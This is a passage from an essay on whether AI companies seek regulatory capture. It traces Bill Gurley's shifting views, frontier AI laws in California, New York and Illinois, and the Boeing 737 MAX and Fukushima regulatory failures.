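When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed. Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and "some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid of rules going too far. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023.

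A person can support licenses for a few extreme models while opposing prior approval for everything else, but Altman did not draw that distinction when Cruz asked. Lima-Strong noted that Altman repeatedly rejected specific proposals for regulation. Altman also promised that OpenAI would release an open model, which it did that August.

None of this proves Altman was insincere in 2023. By 2025 the Trump administration was trying to remove AI rules, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's had become serious competition. Gurley's supporters could say that OpenAI gave up on licensing only because a licensing law had no chance of passing. Even so, the company was now arguing against the kind of rule Gurley thought it wanted.

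Political alliances also shifted. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", according to Mollman. Two years later his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's AI safety bill.

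Experts on AI policy also worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Their main concerns were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

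The interviews show what a small group of 17 informed people feared, but they don't measure how often it happened. Still, the fears are consistent with Stigler's view that an industry would seek whatever use of state power was most profitable. A company that already leads an unregulated market may profit most from having no rules.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, but none requires a license. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

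A rough calculation shows that this affects few startups. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, one training run costs roughly $140 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford a safety report. But as Altman told Ossoff, better algorithms make a fixed computing threshold less reliable, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing.

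New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must also register with the state. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a license, but it only identifies the developers and doesn't let officials decide which models they may release.

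Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for independent audits in 2023, so part of his proposal became law, but the law doesn't include the agency he proposed, which could have stopped a release.

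These laws put their heaviest duties on the companies Gurley expected regulation to protect. They also leave developers free to publish model weights. If the industry has captured AI policy in these states, the evidence is more likely to be in what the laws omit, such as any power to block a dangerous model before release.

Licensing has made little progress in Congress either. Just before Gurley's talk, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licenses for sophisticated general-purpose models, overseen by an independent body. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deployment, which is close to a license in practice. Neither plan had become law by August 2026, when Sacks and Amodei were still arguing about whether an AI agency should exist. The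 bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The federal government has restricted a model without a licensing law. In June 2026, as Kahn noted, the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. That restriction fell on a leading company and did not keep out its smaller rivals.

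## How the talk has been used, and how Gurley's view moved

When an AI company asks for rules, people now often accuse it of regulatory capture. Gurley's talk helped spread the accusation, though others had made it first. By September 2026, Gurley was drawing a different lesson from capture: if AI must have a regulator, the regulator needs real power over the companies.

### Who took up the talk

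When Gurley returned to *All-In* in May 2026, host Jason Calacanis told him that "2,851 Miles" was the "number one rated talk" in the summit's history (transcript of *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips*, 2026). Calacanis gave no figures and was praising his own event as well as his guest.

Some people clearly responded to the talk itself. Not Boring discussed it approvingly, though the newsletter's author partly conceded a reader's complaint about Gurley's choice of cases. Blank wrote his reply for founders who might follow Gurley's advice.

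Others reached the same conclusion without Gurley. Marc Andreessen published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, three months before the summit. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source rivals. Gary Marcus had warned the Senate about capture in May. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun's employer was giving away open-weight models, so he had his own reason to raise the concern.

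### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, was a political test of the argument. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down any copy they still controlled. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules.

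Venture capitalists campaigned hard against the bill. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, of Andreessen Horowitz, as an especially forceful opponent. Like Gurley, opponents worried about the supply of free models. They feared that Meta would stop releasing its best ones if it could be held responsible for how others used them.

Supporters answered that the bill would not burden startups. A company could adapt someone else's covered model without taking on the developer's duties, unless it spent more than $10 million on the extra training. This argument dealt well with the direct costs to startups but less well with the risk that Meta would become more cautious. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, also backed the bill, and neither had an AI business to protect from competitors.

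OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although Gurley's theory predicts that incumbents would support it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a threshold based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, so the bill might cover too few developers. Gurley's allies were worried about how many developers it would hurt. By December, Casado was saying he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

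His firm kept paying for that conversation, however, by backing Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These sums leave out ordinary lobbying, but they complicate the story Gurley told in 2023. Money was buying access, as he said it would, but the larger fund was spending it to oppose regulation.

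### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups.

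Sacks was reasonably concerned about the number of laws. A startup that sells software nationwide may have to read the rules of fifty states, even if most turn out not to apply, and may find it harder than Anthropic to afford the lawyers.

Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. He also pointed to the revenue exemption in California's SB 53, and said that hurting startups would hurt Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.

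Amodei's answer is reasonable for startups that build on Claude, Anthropic's model, because they are its customers. But Anthropic loses a sale when a startup builds on a free open-weight model instead, so it could want its customers to do well and still gain from rules that discouraged startups from using open-weight models. Startups also dispute that the revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A large developer could, for instance, use contracts to pass some of its obligations on to smaller business partners.

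Sacks showed that Anthropic had an interest in regulation and lobbied for it, but not that any particular law met Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* was more careful. It called for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives and treated capture as a possible result of Anthropic getting its way.

Sacks explained his position more fully on All-In in May 2026. He feared that a government agency with the power to approve models would start asking developers for changes to them, and that "safety" would expand to include disinformation and psychological harm. He wanted people to be able to run AI on their own hardware so they would not depend on a company that might be working with the government. He thought competition among the five leading American developers was enough protection for now, and he would use antitrust law aggressively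 if the market shrank to one or two.

Antitrust law can break up a monopoly, but it does little about a dangerous model from a company with plenty of competitors. As Calacanis pointed out, Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which complicates that part of Gurley's argument. An American rule against releasing weights would bind Meta but could not remove Chinese models from the internet. American startups would then either build on Chinese models or, if Washington banned those too, pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Gurley's warning about open source applies best to a ban that also covers Chinese models.

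### The "Dr. Frankenstein theory"

In the same episode, Gurley said Anthropic was a mystery to him because he had never seen a company lead its field and also be the harshest public critic of its own product. His first explanation was regulatory capture. He said Anthropic lobbied hard in state after state and Americans were "deathly afraid" of AI, and he thought the company was very close to getting the regulation it wanted.

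Then Gurley spent a month reading everything he could about Anthropic and developed what he called the Dr. Frankenstein theory. He said he had met people who felt responsible for building a species superior to humans and were excited about it. "I think they're midwifing a deity here," he said. He found this more frightening than regulatory capture.

Gurley did not name the people he had met, and his written evidence is weaker than he made it sound. He relied partly on Amodei's 2024 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems give resources to humans according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. Gurley took this to describe a god that decides what people do. Amodei had offered it as one of several guesses, including a universal basic income, about how people might live once AI does most of the work. Gurley also left out Amodei's statement that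 the systems' judgments would ultimately derive from human values.

Gurley also urged listeners to read the constitution that Anthropic wrote to shape Claude's character. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, which fits poorly with the idea of Claude as a deity. But Anthropic ties that priority to the current period of AI development, so readers can fairly ask what the company expects to happen afterward.

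Anthropic had no comment on the theory, according to Business Insider's *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God*. Amodei had already explained his support for regulation in November 2025, when he told *60 Minutes* he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies policing themselves because it left so much power with a few people. He has also said that Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 over safety concerns, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. That is some evidence of sincerity, since a company interested only in market share would have released Claude, but nobody can know how well that early version would have sold.

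The new theory is hard to reconcile with the old one, in which Anthropic's leaders invent dangers to get protective rules. If they think they are creating something godlike, they probably believe their own warnings. Sacks immediately asked why such people would bother with regulatory capture. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host, suggested that a company trying to build a superhuman AI would want only three or four rivals, under rules it had largely written, with an overseer too ignorant to follow the details: "If the refs don't understand the game, you'll run over the game."

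Sacks then offered a more generous explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and they may believe they are the best people to handle a dangerous technology. He still thought a company that brands itself as safe and its rivals as reckless could end up with a monopoly. Sincere people can lobby for rules that enrich them, so Gurley's two theories could both be true. But if the second is true, there is much less reason to treat Anthropic's warnings as a sales tactic.

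Gurley was still wary of regulation at that point. Pope Leo XIV had just published an encyclical on AI that called for rules and invoked the one Leo XIII wrote about industrial work in 1891. Gurley said the earlier pope "got it dead wrong", because wages had since risen eight- to tenfold and American child labor had fallen from 18 percent to zero. He credited technology, innovation and capitalism. Growth did make it easier for families to keep children in school, but child labor is a poor example to use against regulation, because Congress also banned most of it in 1938. Leo XIII had himself asked for limits on child labor while defending private property.

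### Amodei's proposal and Gurley's reply

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also promised outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices. Under Amodei's plan, independent teams would get roughly the access an employee has. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and evaluate the models and how the company trains them.

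Barrett (2026) reports in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed a slowdown. Barrett was unimpressed, and wrote that if Amodei thinks AI companies should slow down, Amodei can start with his own. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, which is a standard reason for wanting a common rule. But Barrett is right that companies can adopt stricter testing without waiting for Congress or the United Nations.

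Writers on both the left and the right were suspicious of the companies' role. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that "capture" was the wrong word because big business had originated the rules. Stigler would have seen less difference between originating rules and capturing them, since he thought industries usually acquire regulation rather than take it over later.

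Gurley replied to Amodei on X on September 16. He wrote that he still disliked regulation because it is hard to design well and very easy to capture, but that if people insisted on it, they should at least try to get it right. He had recently studied the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and he said investigators had found regulatory capture to be the central failure in both. He concluded that if safety comes first, the regulator must have power over the companies and responsibility for the result. He thought a friendly third party with many ties to the companies was a flawed design from the start. The fullest account of the post is a Chinese one, 东方财富网's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026).

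Before Gurley, a July op-ed in The Korea Times (2026) used Boeing this way. It blamed the crashes on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that Boeing had lobbied to be less strict. It concluded that a strong, expert and insulated regulator would be good for the AI industry, because the public would not otherwise trust it.

### Boeing and Fukushima

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not recover. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not made clear to the agency how powerful the software had become.

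Official inquiries only partly support Gurley's description. In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also criticized Boeing's influence over that oversight and described FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favor, which is close to capture. The crash investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia paid much more attention to the software, the sensor and what pilots had been told. A panel appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegating work to manufacturers was basically sound.

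Some of the evidence people cite for capture concerns only Boeing, not the FAA. 5CLPP's *Regulatory Capture at the FAA* recounts how a Boeing manager, Ed Pierson, complained that the military would never tolerate Boeing's attitude to safety. The head of the 737 program allegedly replied that the military is "not a profit-making organization". If he said this, it shows commercial pressure inside Boeing.

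Fukushima fits Gurley's argument better. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's independent commission, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called it a man-made disaster and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's owner. The nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out all power at the plant, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem. Electric companies had also lobbied against binding rules for severe accidents, partly because new rules might help people who were suing to close their plants.

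Kurokawa's commission explicitly described regulatory capture, so Gurley was right to cite him. A separate government inquiry gave more weight to poor preparation by Tepco and the authorities.

Neither case proves that more authority is all a regulator needs. Both agencies already had formal authority over the companies. The FAA could refuse to certify a plane, and NISA could press Tepco to protect its reactors. But they were too close to the industries they regulated and, at important moments, lacked information. Tepco calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 meters, far above the plant's defenses, but did not give NISA the figure until four days before the disaster.

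Amodei's evaluators might have helped with that last problem. Someone with an employee's access to Tepco could have found the calculation in 2008. But an evaluator without the power to order a higher seawall or close the plant could only have told NISA, which was already too close to Tepco. AI regulation would need both evaluators who can see inside the companies and an agency that can act on what they find.

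Anthropic had already proposed something closer to this in June. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic's framework would require large developers to report serious security incidents to an agency and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient.

It matters who assigns the evaluators because a company that chooses its own can get a lenient review without bribing anyone. In a hypothetical example, two evaluators compete for a developer's $2 million contract. The winner finds a flaw that delays a new model by a month and costs the developer $100 million in sales. The next year the developer hires the other one, and both evaluators learn that careful work can lose them contracts. If an agency assigns the contracts, evaluators can't win business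 by being lenient. Gurley's criticism is therefore strong against evaluators chosen by the companies, but weaker against the June framework.

Power was the harder part. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quoted those terms from Politico and called the bill "a bad joke". The 737 MAX shows how those terms could fail, because a crash would easily have passed the threshold of 50, but before the first one the FAA did not know enough about the software to call the danger imminent. A rule like this works best once a disaster or a very lucky warning has revealed the danger.

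### What changed in Gurley's argument

In 2023 Gurley warned that capture produces too much of the wrong regulation, which raises costs and keeps out newcomers. His 2026 examples involve the opposite problem. The FAA and NISA demanded less of Boeing and Tepco than safety required, a pattern Carpenter calls "corrosive capture".

The remedies differ too. In the 2023 talk, Gurley treated Silicon Valley's distance from Washington as an advantage and used "first, do no harm" to advise Congress to hold back. Distance from the regulator would not have prevented the 737 MAX deaths. In September, he wanted a regulator that was independent of the companies and able to overrule them.

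Gurley did not come to support AI licensing. His September advice was conditional, and he kept both of his old objections to regulation. But aircraft designs and nuclear reactors need government approval before anyone can use them, so his own examples come from licensing systems. A regulator that can stop an unsafe model before release would be hard to distinguish from the agency Altman proposed in 2023. It would also be more valuable to capture, because a company that controlled it could block rivals' models as well as protect its own.
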